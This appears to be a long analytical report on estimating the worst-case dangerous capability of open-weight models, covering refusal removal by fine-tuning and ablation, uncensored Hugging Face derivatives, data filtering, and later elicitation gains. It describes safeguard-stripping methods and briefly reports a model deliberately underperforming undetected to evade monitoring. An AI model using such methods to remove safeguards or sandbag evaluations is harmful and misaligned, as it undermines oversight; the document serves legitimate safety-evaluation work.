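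In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much refusals reduce the effective dangerous capability of Meta's Llama 3 models at different sizes. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. As a proxy for effective dangerous capability, they multiplied each model's accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions by the share of open-ended bioweapons requests it complied with. The safety gap is the increase in this product after the safeguards are removed.

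| Llama 3 model | Biology accuracy (before and after) | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 8 billion | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The release version of the largest model looks hardly more dangerous than that of the smallest, but without refusals, the largest model's product is twice the smallest's. The gap between the release version and the version without refusals grows from 0.32 for the smallest model to 0.65 for the largest, though not at every step, because the 70-billion-parameter model refused less to begin with. Accuracy stayed the same without refusals, which suggests that Meta's safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. The product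 may overstate the danger, since a model that does well on harmless biology questions may do worse on harmful ones.

A model may refuse a task that it also lacks the ability to do. In July 2026 Anthropic reported testing whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The release version refused, while the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability required. Only the second result is evidence of inability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, a helpful-only variant did better than Opus 5 at planning and running such a campaign. A test of a version that refused could have missed that improvement.

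### Damage from removing the refusals

A developer that wants a helpful-only model may have to make one. Bowen and colleagues point out that a checkpoint from before the safety measures may not exist, because developers can train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes alignment work that ran from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

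Training the refusals away can also damage the model. Fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score for answer quality on harmless trivia from 0.93 to 0.70. The 405-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from 0.97 to 0.92. The multiple-choice scores stayed the same, so an evaluator who looked only at those would have missed the damage.

Dombrowski and colleagues also tried refusal ablation, which needs no further training. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction. The 8-billion-parameter model then complied with 98% of the bioweapons requests, compared with 73% after fine-tuning, and its answer quality was 0.92. Its product rose from 0.53 to about 0.73. A developer that tested only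 the fine-tuned version would have reported the lower figure, while outsiders could have used ablation to start from a higher one.

Ablation sometimes fails, as it did on Alibaba's smallest Qwen 2.5 model. Fine-tuning that model on the harmful examples lowered its compliance from 74% to 51%. A developer should therefore try several methods and keep the version that complies most while losing the least capability. This takes little compute, since none of the fine-tuning runs on the 51 examples took more than 24 steps.

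The developer also has to check that the model no longer refuses requests. Bowen and colleagues found that models Meta had tested for hacking "without guardrails" still refused some requests. A model that never refuses could still deliberately do badly at a task. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

Keeping a helpful-only version creates a security risk, because anyone who steals it gets a capable model with no refusals to remove. Bowen and colleagues think strict access controls can manage the risk. OpenAI now encrypts its Astra checkpoints and restricts access to them.

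### What a base model can and cannot show

A base model may respond to an exam question by writing another one, because documents in its training data often continue that way. A low score may then mean only that the model hasn't learned to respond to questions with answers. Evaluators can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested their base models this way in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

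A developer can use a base model's probabilities to test whether it knows a fact, but not whether it can break into a network over several hours. To test that, the developer must first teach the base model to follow instructions and use tools. With a leading model, this could mean repeating much of the expensive training that produced the release version. Although the developer already has the base model, it is the most expensive of the three versions to test properly.

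Fine-tuning both versions at length may be worth the expense, because the version that scores higher at first may not score higher in the end. Suppose the release version starts at 40 on some test and levels off at 58 after fine-tuning, while the base model starts at 10 and reaches 35 after a short run and 62 after a long one. A developer that compared them after the short run would choose the release version and underestimate the score an attacker could reach with the base model by four points.

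### The strongest version an attacker could hold

Which versions a developer has to consider depends on how outsiders get access.

| Outsider | Release version | Helpful-only model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads published weights | Yes | Can make one by removing refusals | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Uses hosted fine-tuning | If the host offers it | If the host offers it or its controls fail | If the host offers it |
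| Steals the developer's files | Yes | Yes, if the developer has made one | Yes, if the developer has kept it |

A downloader can remove refusals even from a very large model. Dombrowski and colleagues did so with the 405-billion-parameter Llama in 20 training steps on one machine with eight H100 chips. Recovering an unpublished base model is much harder, because later training has changed the weights and the downloader has no copy of the earlier ones.

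Let C_a be the set of checkpoints that actor a can obtain, and let S_a(c) be the best score that actor can reach from checkpoint c. The actor's best result is

M_a = max S_a(c), over all c in C_a.

The developer should start from the strongest version an attacker could have, meaning the one that scores highest after fine-tuning. If it leaves that version out, an outsider could beat its score with no more skill, data or computing power. When the developer can't tell which version is strongest, it has to fine-tune more than one and report the highest score.

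A developer can also tune an internal version that is stronger than any version outsiders can get. Suppose the danger threshold is 70 and, with the same training, the internal version scores 66 and the release version 60. Reporting 66 makes the estimate for downloaders six points more cautious, but not the estimate for a thief who takes the internal version. The estimate for downloaders would also be no more cautious if the internal version were better at general tasks but not at the dangerous one.

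If the internal version had reached 72, the developer could still go ahead with the release, but it would have to show separately that the release version stays below the threshold. It would also need to ask whether outsiders could close the gap by continuing the training.

The released version of gpt-oss was a slightly later checkpoint than the one Wallace and colleagues had fine-tuned. The two were similar in capability, so the mismatch probably causes only a minor error, but any improvement in the last stage of training gave outsiders a slightly better model to start from.

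### Knowledge that every version lacks

If a developer filters hazardous text out of the pre-training data, all three versions of the model lack the knowledge in that text. O'Brien and colleagues tested how hard it is to put that knowledge back. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological-threat vocabulary, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

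The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, whereas defences added after pre-training had failed after several hundred steps.

Training on unrelated text did not restore the missing knowledge either. Refusals are far easier to weaken. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on 50 examples with safe answers raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's compliance with bioweapons requests from 0% to 74%. The model already had the knowledge, so the training only had to weaken its refusals.

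A developer that fine-tuned a filtered model for a few hundred steps would probably see performance stay low and could mistake that for a lasting limit. O'Brien and colleagues write that even 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. Their attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at three dollars per chip-hour. An attacker with a million dollars could buy thousands of times as much computing.

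Data would probably run out first. The fine-tuning text came from a collection of 24,453 documents, which was part of a project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues expect truly hazardous material to be harder to assemble, but they do not know how the effort spent on it relates to the skill it adds. Their evidence also comes from small models that had no instruction training and were tested on multiple-choice questions.

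To find out what further pre-training could add, a developer can train the model on the documents its filter removed and then repeat the later training. The filter has already picked out the relevant text, which an outsider would have to find again, so the result would be a cautious estimate of what an outsider could gain.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini may be a poor substitute for this test. OpenAI removed some of gpt-oss's training data using filters it had developed for GPT-4o. If it used similar filters for o4-mini, both models lacked much of the same material, and comparing them could not show what restoring that material would add.

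An attacker may not need to put the knowledge back into the weights, because the filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. They note that if a search tool can find the passage, a person could find it too, which limits how much the model adds. A developer should still test a filtered model with documents and a browser, because a test without them measures only what is stored in the model's weights.

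### Whether the choice matters once refusals are gone

One could object that the versions differ mainly in whether they refuse, so it doesn't matter which one is fine-tuned once the refusals are gone. The Llama results give this some support, since biology accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the release version's score under every method of removing refusals.

Current testing practice broadly fits this view. Anthropic's influence-campaign tests, Thinking Machines Lab's tests of Inkling and OpenAI's study of gpt-oss all used model versions with refusals reduced or removed, and none started from a base model.

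You can't reliably tell from a product's name whether the model's refusals have been removed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos is still not a helpful-only model. Anthropic reported that the previous version, Mythos 5.1, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

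The objection is convincing for recalling facts after light training. It is less convincing for long tasks, because the Llama runs lasted at most 62 steps and adjusted only small adapters, which is too little training for most differences between starting points to appear. Dombrowski and colleagues also began every run from an instruction-trained model, so their results don't show how well a base model could perform after fine-tuning. The method of removing refusals also greatly affected the quality of the answers.

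A developer that publishes only a release version can reasonably start fine-tuning from a carefully made helpful-only copy of the final weights. If the developer also publishes the base model, or thinks a thief could take it, it also needs to do a long fine-tuning run from the base model. If it filtered the pre-training data, it also has to test further pre-training, because starting from a different checkpoint will not supply what the filter removed.

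## One developer's effort against many outside attempts

A developer that starts from the right checkpoint still makes only a limited number of fine-tuning runs. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can make more. The developer's score is an upper bound only if none of those attempts beats it, and the best of many attempts usually scores well above a typical one.

### The best of ten and the best of a thousand

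Fine-tuning runs with similar data and budgets still give different scores, because they differ in their settings, examples and random seeds. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 3 points, so that about two-thirds of runs score between 37 and 43. Someone who makes n independent runs and keeps the best should expect

expected best = μ + σ × e(n),

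where μ is the average, σ is the standard deviation and e(n) is how many standard deviations the best of n draws lies above the average.

| Runs | e(n) | Expected best if the average is 40 | Expected best if the average is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 47.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 49.7 | 39.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 51.6 | 41.6 |

A developer that averages 40 and makes ten runs should expect a best score of about 44.6. If 1,000 outsiders with the same average make one run each, their best should be about 49.7. If the outsiders average only 30, their best should be about 39.7, which is below the developer's. The two sides should expect the same best score when the developer's average is about 5.1 points higher, or 3 × (3.24 − 1.54).

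A lead of 5.1 points gives the developer only about an even chance of holding the top score, because each side's best score varies by luck. To be about 95% sure of holding it, the developer would need a lead of between 8 and 9 points. With no lead, each of the 1,010 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the developer, with 10 of them, has about a 1% chance, whatever the distribution of scores.

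Clymer's comparison of labour and skill mainly gives a reason to expect a high average from the developer, and this calculation shows how large a lead the developer needs. The exact number of outsiders matters less than their average. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 outsiders raises their expected best by only 1.8 points, so misjudging their average by five points is a bigger mistake than miscounting them tenfold.

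### Differences in luck and in method

Some of the variation between runs comes from the test. With 500 questions, the standard error of about 2.2 points calculated earlier would account for more than half of the variance in the example. On fresh questions, the outsiders' best model would then score about 44.5 on average instead of 49.7, and the developer's about 42.2 instead of 44.6. The gap would shrink from 5.1 points to 2.4, and an attacker would benefit only from the 2.4 points that remain.

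Differences in method make it more likely that an outsider will beat the developer. Outsiders use different data, training procedures and tools, so their scores probably vary more than a single team's. If their scores average 30 with a standard deviation of 6, the best of 1,000 should reach 49.4. That would beat the developer's 44.6, even though the outsiders' average is ten points lower.

Public models show a similar pattern. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) tested more than 2,000 versions of four small open-weight models on 2,500 questions in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning.

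| Original model | Versions tested | Average version | Best official version | Best version of all | Rank of best official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 41st |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | About 57th |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 30th |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 62nd |

The average version scored 11 to 18 points below the best official one, but an outsider's version scored highest in every family. For Mistral 7B, the oldest of the four models, the lead was 14 points. In the Qwen2.5 7B family, 29 versions beat the official one, but none by more than 0.8 points, which is within the test's standard error. Scores may bunch together like this near a limit set by the original weights. The normal distribution has no such limit, so it can exaggerate what thousands of extra attempts would add.

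These comparisons are easier for outsiders than the comparison in the upper-bound claim, because the official versions were general-purpose products that their developers had not fine-tuned to score as high as possible on these tests. A red team that had fine-tuned the models for that purpose might have closed much of the gap.

The best result sometimes came from a company rather than a hobbyist. Nvidia, the chipmaker, made the version of Llama 3.1 8B that scored highest on a set of mathematics problems, with 96.0% compared with 83.2% for the official version. A developer that thinks of outsiders as a crowd of amateurs could overlook the few who are most likely to beat its official version.

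### What the public derivatives are attempts to do

Hugging Face is the largest public site for sharing AI models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article by the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), reported that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. Using 6,500 in the formula as the number of attempts to add a dangerous skill would be a mistake.

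Many of the uploaded models with their safeguards removed are copies. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models of this kind, uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies, which store the weights at lower precision to run on ordinary computers. The originals derive from many different models, and 41% of all the uploads were small, with three to eight billion parameters. To judge whether a developer's score for its own model will hold, we need the number of attempts on that model's weights.

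Counts from different studies do not show a trend either. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 modified models a year earlier, but it used a wider search that included words such as "roleplay".

More importantly, most of these uploads are attempts to remove refusals, and a refusal rate cannot fall below zero. Once the developer has made a helpful-only model that answers nearly everything, another thousand uncensored versions can hardly improve on it. Adding skill is different, because a score for finding errors in protocols or breaking into networks may still have a good deal of room to rise with repeated attempts.

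Removing a model's refusals also takes much less effort than improving its skills in biology or hacking. Heretic, a free tool released in late 2025, removes refusals with a single command, and its user needs no expertise in either field. Wallace and colleagues needed specialised data and training environments to try to improve those skills.

Sokhansanj found that modified models complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, compared with 18.8% for unmodified ones. That is a large increase in compliance, but compliance rates don't measure whether the answers would work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the tool turns a model into "an answering machine".

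Some uploaders do advertise dangerous skills. Stokel-Walker describes a version of GLM-5.3 "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose creators say it has produced working ransomware. Even if that is true, the original model may already have had the skill. Anthropic had found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. To show that fine-tuning added something, the uploaders would have to compare their version with one modified only to remove refusals.

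The number of people trying to add a dangerous skill to a given model is therefore probably far below the number of uploads, although people who train models in private leave no public trace. If only 50 of the 1,000 outsiders in the example were trying, the expected best result would fall from 49.7 to 46.7, still above the developer's 44.6.

### Attempts that copy one another

The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but outsiders often use the same methods. According to 10a Labs, producers used Heretic for 54% of the new original models in the first quarter of 2026. In the four and a half months after Heretic's release, total output rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338. Much of that increase came from repeated use of one method, so the variety of attempts grew less than their number.

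Fine-tuning in general shows a hint of the same pattern. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that two fine-tunes of the same model tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the original. They compared descriptions such as licence, language and task, so this is only indirect evidence that the fine-tunes' test scores would be similar too.

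If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected best becomes

μ + σ × √(1 − ρ) × e(n).

If outsiders' attempts have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 1,000 falls from 49.7 to 46.9, about what 56 independent attempts would achieve. But the developer's runs are also correlated, probably more strongly, because they share staff, data and software. With a correlation of 0.8, the developer's expected best from ten runs falls from 44.6 to 42.1. The gap is then 4.8 points, almost the same as before. Correlation narrows the gap substantially only if outsiders' attempts are at least as correlated as the developer's runs.

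Correlation also makes the outcome less predictable. If half of the outsiders share a poor method, they will do badly together, and if someone publishes a good one, many will improve at once. Outsiders can also build on each other's weights. Laufer and colleagues recorded 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1, spread over several generations. Someone who starts from the best existing derivative is drawing from a different distribution than someone who starts from IBM's release.

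### How one success reaches people who could not produce it

The four groups in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI differ in the number and quality of their fine-tuning attempts, which both affect the outsiders' best score. Ordinary users make no attempts. Skilled developers may make a great many, but with a low average score. Professional teams make fewer but better attempts. Well-resourced actors are the smallest group, and each may be as capable as the model's developer.

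A few organisations as capable as the developer can reach a higher score than a much larger number of less capable developers. Suppose five well-resourced organisations each make ten runs, with the same average score as the developer, 40, and the same standard deviation, 3. The best of their 50 runs should score about 46.7, whereas the best score from 1,000 skilled developers who average 30 should be 39.7. With five equal rivals, the developer has only a one-in-six chance of having the highest score.

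Tse and colleagues argue that the way these groups interact matters more than any group alone. An open-weight release reaches all of them at once, and the developer can't admit some and exclude others. If P(t) is the best score among the derivatives that people have published by date t, then

M_a(t) ≥ P(t), for every actor a who can find and run the published models.

An ordinary user's best score can therefore depend entirely on the work of a company the user has never dealt with. But Tse and colleagues point to an obstacle with the largest models, which take a lot of computing power to run as well as to fine-tune.

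The biology start-up that METR mentioned in its review of gpt-oss would be one such company. Suppose it wants a model to help its customers with failed experiments. It pays biologists to correct thousands of protocols, retrains gpt-oss on them for months and publishes the weights to attract business. A hobbyist then uses Heretic to remove the refusals, another compresses the result, and someone with no machine-learning skill downloads it. Nobody involved needs both the ability to improve the model and the wish to cause harm.

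The start-up's data is the main problem for the upper-bound claim. A company that earns money from better laboratory advice can keep paying experts for years, while a developer's red team usually works to a release date. The company would also have no reason to hide its work or see itself as a threat. A developer that counts only malicious actors as "relevant" will leave the start-up out, even though the start-up's work may determine what malicious actors can download.

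Commercial fine-tunes already spread in this way, at least when the aim is to remove refusals. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Others made 73 repackaged versions of it. 10a Labs also found 77 software projects that used either this model or Venice's service, including at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals.

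Such copies make a successful version hard to withdraw. On average, people repackaged each original in the 10a Labs survey 2.4 times. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, and the busiest takes requests from the public. The account responsible for 11% of the copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but this does not affect copies under other accounts or on other sites. In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, Stokel-Walker found that the creator of that version still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with the safeguards removed.

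Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between doing so and offering such models to everyone. The gap would be wider for a model with added skill, because far fewer people could make one.

### Finding the best version

A published success helps an attacker only if the attacker can recognise it. Kahana and colleagues picked the best little-used version in each of the four families, on each of five tests and on the tests combined, which gave 24 winners. For 19 of them, the uploader had published no performance results. Over 90% of the versions of Llama 3.1 8B had at most 15 downloads a month. An attacker who picks a version at random should expect the average score, and one who tests ten should expect the best score among those ten, however many others exist.

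Popularity is a poor guide to quality and is also hard to measure. Sokhansanj found that the top 5% of providers of modified models accounted for more than 60% of downloads. He cautions that download counts don't show how many people use a model, because one person may download it several times, and people who use it through a hosting service may not be counted.

A systematic search can find the good versions with fairly few questions. Kahana and colleagues asked every version a few questions, then tested the best 100 further. With an average of 50 questions per version, their method typically found one of the four best versions in each family. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 31,000 questions in total, whereas asking every version all 2,500 questions would take 1.5 million.

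Finding a better derivative requires a test that scores answers reliably. For hacking, an attacker can use public capture-the-flag challenges. In biology, someone who lacks the expertise to fix a failed experiment would also struggle to tell which model gives the right advice. A better derivative could therefore go unnoticed for longer than in hacking, unless the company that made it publishes the results.

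## Techniques that appear after the evaluation

A model's weights stay the same after release, but the methods for retraining and using them keep improving. If a developer tested its model in August 2025, anyone who kept a copy of the weights can retrain it with the training methods, data and teacher models of December 2026, which were not available to the developer at the time of the test.

### Where later gains come from

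Later gains can come from better training methods, new data, stronger models used as teachers, and better tools. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects early examples of each.

A better training method can get more out of the same examples. DeepMind made five changes to how it fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of AlphaCode, a model that solves programming problems, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.4%. Two of the changes produced almost all of the gain, so a team that had tried only the other three would have seen almost no improvement.

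New training data can be existing material prepared in a better way. Google fine-tuned its PaLM model on scientific papers after improving its text cleaning to preserve the mathematical notation. On two hard sets of problems, the fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters beat the original version with 540 billion. An outsider could similarly find a better way to prepare material that the developer had already tried.

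A weaker model can learn by copying worked answers from a stronger "teacher" model. Davidson and colleagues point out that this cannot improve the largest existing models, because it requires a better model. But a model with no stronger teacher when its developer tests it may have several a year later. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that open models can gain hazardous skill from a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI gained no more than four points by training gpt-oss on a stronger model's solutions to hacking challenges, but it could use only the teachers available in 2025.

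Better tools can help even if nobody retrains the model. After the test, people may build a better program for managing long tasks, or a new specialised search engine. A little fine-tuning can then teach the model to use the tool well.

### Gains expressed as training compute

An improvement of five points on one test may be worth more than ten points on another, so Davidson and colleagues compared techniques by converting each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

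One of their examples is a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many answers to a mathematics problem. Other researchers had people check each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer, which raised the verifier's score by about 8 points. Using about 200 times as much training compute had raised it by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, the 8-point improvement equals the gain from using about eight times as much compute (200^(8/20)).

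| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 | None | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a verifier | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a teacher model | About 10 | 2.5% | Unchanged |

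Most of the techniques they studied improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training. They estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. Far more people can afford those sums than can afford to train such a model, so many of the outsiders a developer has to consider can use a new technique that works.

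These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often had to compare models that differed in other ways. They calculated that PaLM's mathematics training combined with majority voting gave a gain equivalent to 1.2 million times the compute, and they regarded some estimates of this kind as implausibly high. The gains also depend on the test. Training a model to follow instructions was equivalent to using more than 3,900 times the compute on a test of following instructions, but gave no gain on many other language tests.

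One also can't simply multiply the gains from different techniques together. AlphaCode's score fell from 12.4% to 12.2% when DeepMind's researchers added a sixth technique, a way of choosing which solutions to submit. Davidson and colleagues left open how much techniques add in combination and whether the gains grow or shrink in larger models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) refines the measure by letting the gain vary with training compute, because some improvements to training help large models more than small ones. A multiplier can therefore appear to grow over the years only because developers are training larger models. A developer that measures a gain on a small model and assumes it holds for a model a thousand times larger may be badly wrong.

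*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after pre-training provide a gain each year equivalent to tripling the compute. It notes that nearly all the techniques researchers had studied in terms of equivalent compute dated from 2022 and 2023. The estimate describes progress across the field, and some of that progress may not carry over to an old set of weights.

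### METR's measurement and later results

In 2024 METR compared OpenAI's improvements to GPT-4 with those an outside team could make. It tested a series of agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, including setting up web servers, fixing faulty computers and answering science questions. With the same simple program around the model, the base version of GPT-4 scored about 5% and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 scored about 30%. METR put the difference at 26 points, comparable to the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4.

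METR's own work then raised the score by 8 points to 38%, the gain mentioned earlier that could be due to chance. METR had added tools for browsing and editing files, and had trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. It tentatively concluded that a model is hard to improve dramatically once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

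That conclusion supports the argument that gpt-oss's original training had already made the easy gains. But METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model, so the 26 points may overstate what OpenAI's training added. METR also expected that there was still considerable room for improvement.

Later tests of tools are mostly consistent with METR's tentative conclusion. METR (2026) compared its own simple agent programs with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. It measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Code did better than METR's program in 50.7% of resampled results with Claude Opus 4.5, which is about chance, and Codex did better in 14.5% with GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

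These programs were designed for a human to check in on, while METR's agents worked alone, so a program built for unsupervised attacks might do better. GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 5% to 71% on one kind of hacking task also shows how much a better program can add when the first one was poor. If a developer already tests with good tools, later ones will probably improve less on its results.

Fine-tuning has become easier to automate. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an AI agent ten hours on one H100 chip to train a small base model for a particular test. Overall, the agents' models scored lower than the developers' official versions of the four base models, which averaged 51.1% across seven tests. But on a test of calling software functions, one agent trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version.

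By November 2026, the agents had improved further. On the same benchmark, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 4.5% to 36.5%. Alibaba's official version averaged 44.8%, so the agent closed about 79% of the gap. The agent's version again beat the official one at calling functions, 93.5% to 84%, but scored lower on graduate-level science questions, 30.5% to 33.3%.

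As with the public derivatives on Hugging Face, outperforming an official version is easier than outperforming a dedicated red team. These results are more relevant to the developer's advantage in labour. An outsider who couldn't hire a machine-learning engineer at the time of the developer's test may later be able to rent an AI agent that does much of the engineer's work, though the agent would still need suitable data and a way to score answers.

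### How a limit estimated from old models held up

These studies cover only a few models each. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the scores of about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate how well people can make a model perform after pre-training, given its pre-training compute. They then checked whether a limit estimated from earlier models held for later ones.

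They plotted each model's score on a test against the pre-training compute of its base model. Many models share a base, so at each level of compute there is a spread of scores from different kinds of later training. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve intended to lie above 98% of them:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C)).

Here C is the pre-training compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is how far the curve can rise above y₀, and a and b set where and how steeply it rises. The fit penalises a model above the curve about 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve towards the top of the spread of scores.

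Zhang and colleagues chose the 98th percentile instead of the highest score because a single odd result can determine the highest score. One model built on the smallest Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a set of reasoning problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The higher-scoring model's training data may have contained the test's answers, although the researchers did not investigate this.

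One paper divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. It fitted a curve to the models from each of the first three periods and tested that curve on the models from the next period.

| Test | Main skill | 98th-percentile score at 10²⁴ training operations | Later models compared with the earlier curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% | Within the expected share |
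| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Within the expected share |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 54% | Within the expected share |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56% | Within the expected share |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some exceeded it, mainly in the earliest comparison |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult mathematics | 54% | Too many exceeded it |

On the first four tests, the share of later models that scored below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The 2% error is in the share of models, so a model that beat the curve by 20 points would count the same as one that beat it by half a point.

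This result is too weak to support the upper-bound claim. If a model has 650 derivatives, about 13 would lie above even a perfectly accurate curve, and an attacker may want one of those 13. Each comparison also extended only one period ahead, and the later periods lasted three months each.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models released between March 2025, when the leaderboard closed, and March 2026. They separated models built on base families already on the leaderboard from those built on new families. The models from old families are the closest match to an attacker's situation, because they combine old weights with newer fine-tuning. The curve from early 2025 generally remained above the later models' best scores, except in mathematics. There, the limit rose mainly for models with the most pre-training compute, and models with less showed little sign of a general improvement.

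On most of these tests, models did not exceed the earlier limit after another year of public fine-tuning, which gives developers some reassurance. But many of the newly tested models were those with the most likes on Hugging Face, and Kahana and colleagues found that the best versions often attract little attention. The people who made the newly tested models also were not trying to build weapons or break into networks.

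Grouping models by size instead of compute shows a much larger rise in mathematics. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 98th-percentile mathematics score rose from 0.03 at the start of their data to 0.94 at the end. On MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test, it rose from 0.15 to 0.52.

An attacker who kept the weights of an old 13-billion-parameter model could not expect all of that improvement, because the figures compare different base models of the same size. Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so training a model on 18 trillion tokens takes about nine times as much compute as training one of the same size on 2 trillion. The 91-point rise in mathematics comes from both better base models and better fine-tuning, and the attacker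 would benefit only from the better fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning also had more room to improve scores in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the limit for models with further training, whereas in mathematics they scored well below it. Hacking may resemble mathematics more than a knowledge test does, because it takes many steps and a program can check the result. If so, a low hacking score should get an earlier expiry date than a low score on biology facts. This comparison is tentative because Zhang and colleagues tested neither hacking nor biology, and OpenAI found gpt-oss hard to improve at hacking.

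### Putting a date on a claim

A developer can turn an expected rate of improvement into an expiry date. If outsiders' best score starts level with the developer's and rises by r points a month, the safety margin lasts for

(T − S_dev) / r months.

If later techniques raise the score by half a point a month, an 8-point margin lasts 16 months. It lasts 8 months at one point a month and 4 months at two. If the developer thinks the best outside team could already beat its score by 3 points, only 5 points of the margin remain for later techniques, and those last 10, 5 or 2.5 months at the same rates.

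The studies above suggest some values for r, though none of them measured dangerous skills.

| Evidence | Points a month | Life of an 8-point margin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate of three times the compute a year | 0.35 | 23 months | Informal, and converted to points using one mathematics test |
| METR's work on GPT-4 agents, over roughly a year | 0.7 | 12 months | Could be chance |
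| Zhang and colleagues, knowledge test, 13 billion parameters | 0.8 | 10 months | Includes better base models |
| Zhang and colleagues, mathematics, 13 billion parameters | 2.0 | 4 months | Includes better base models |

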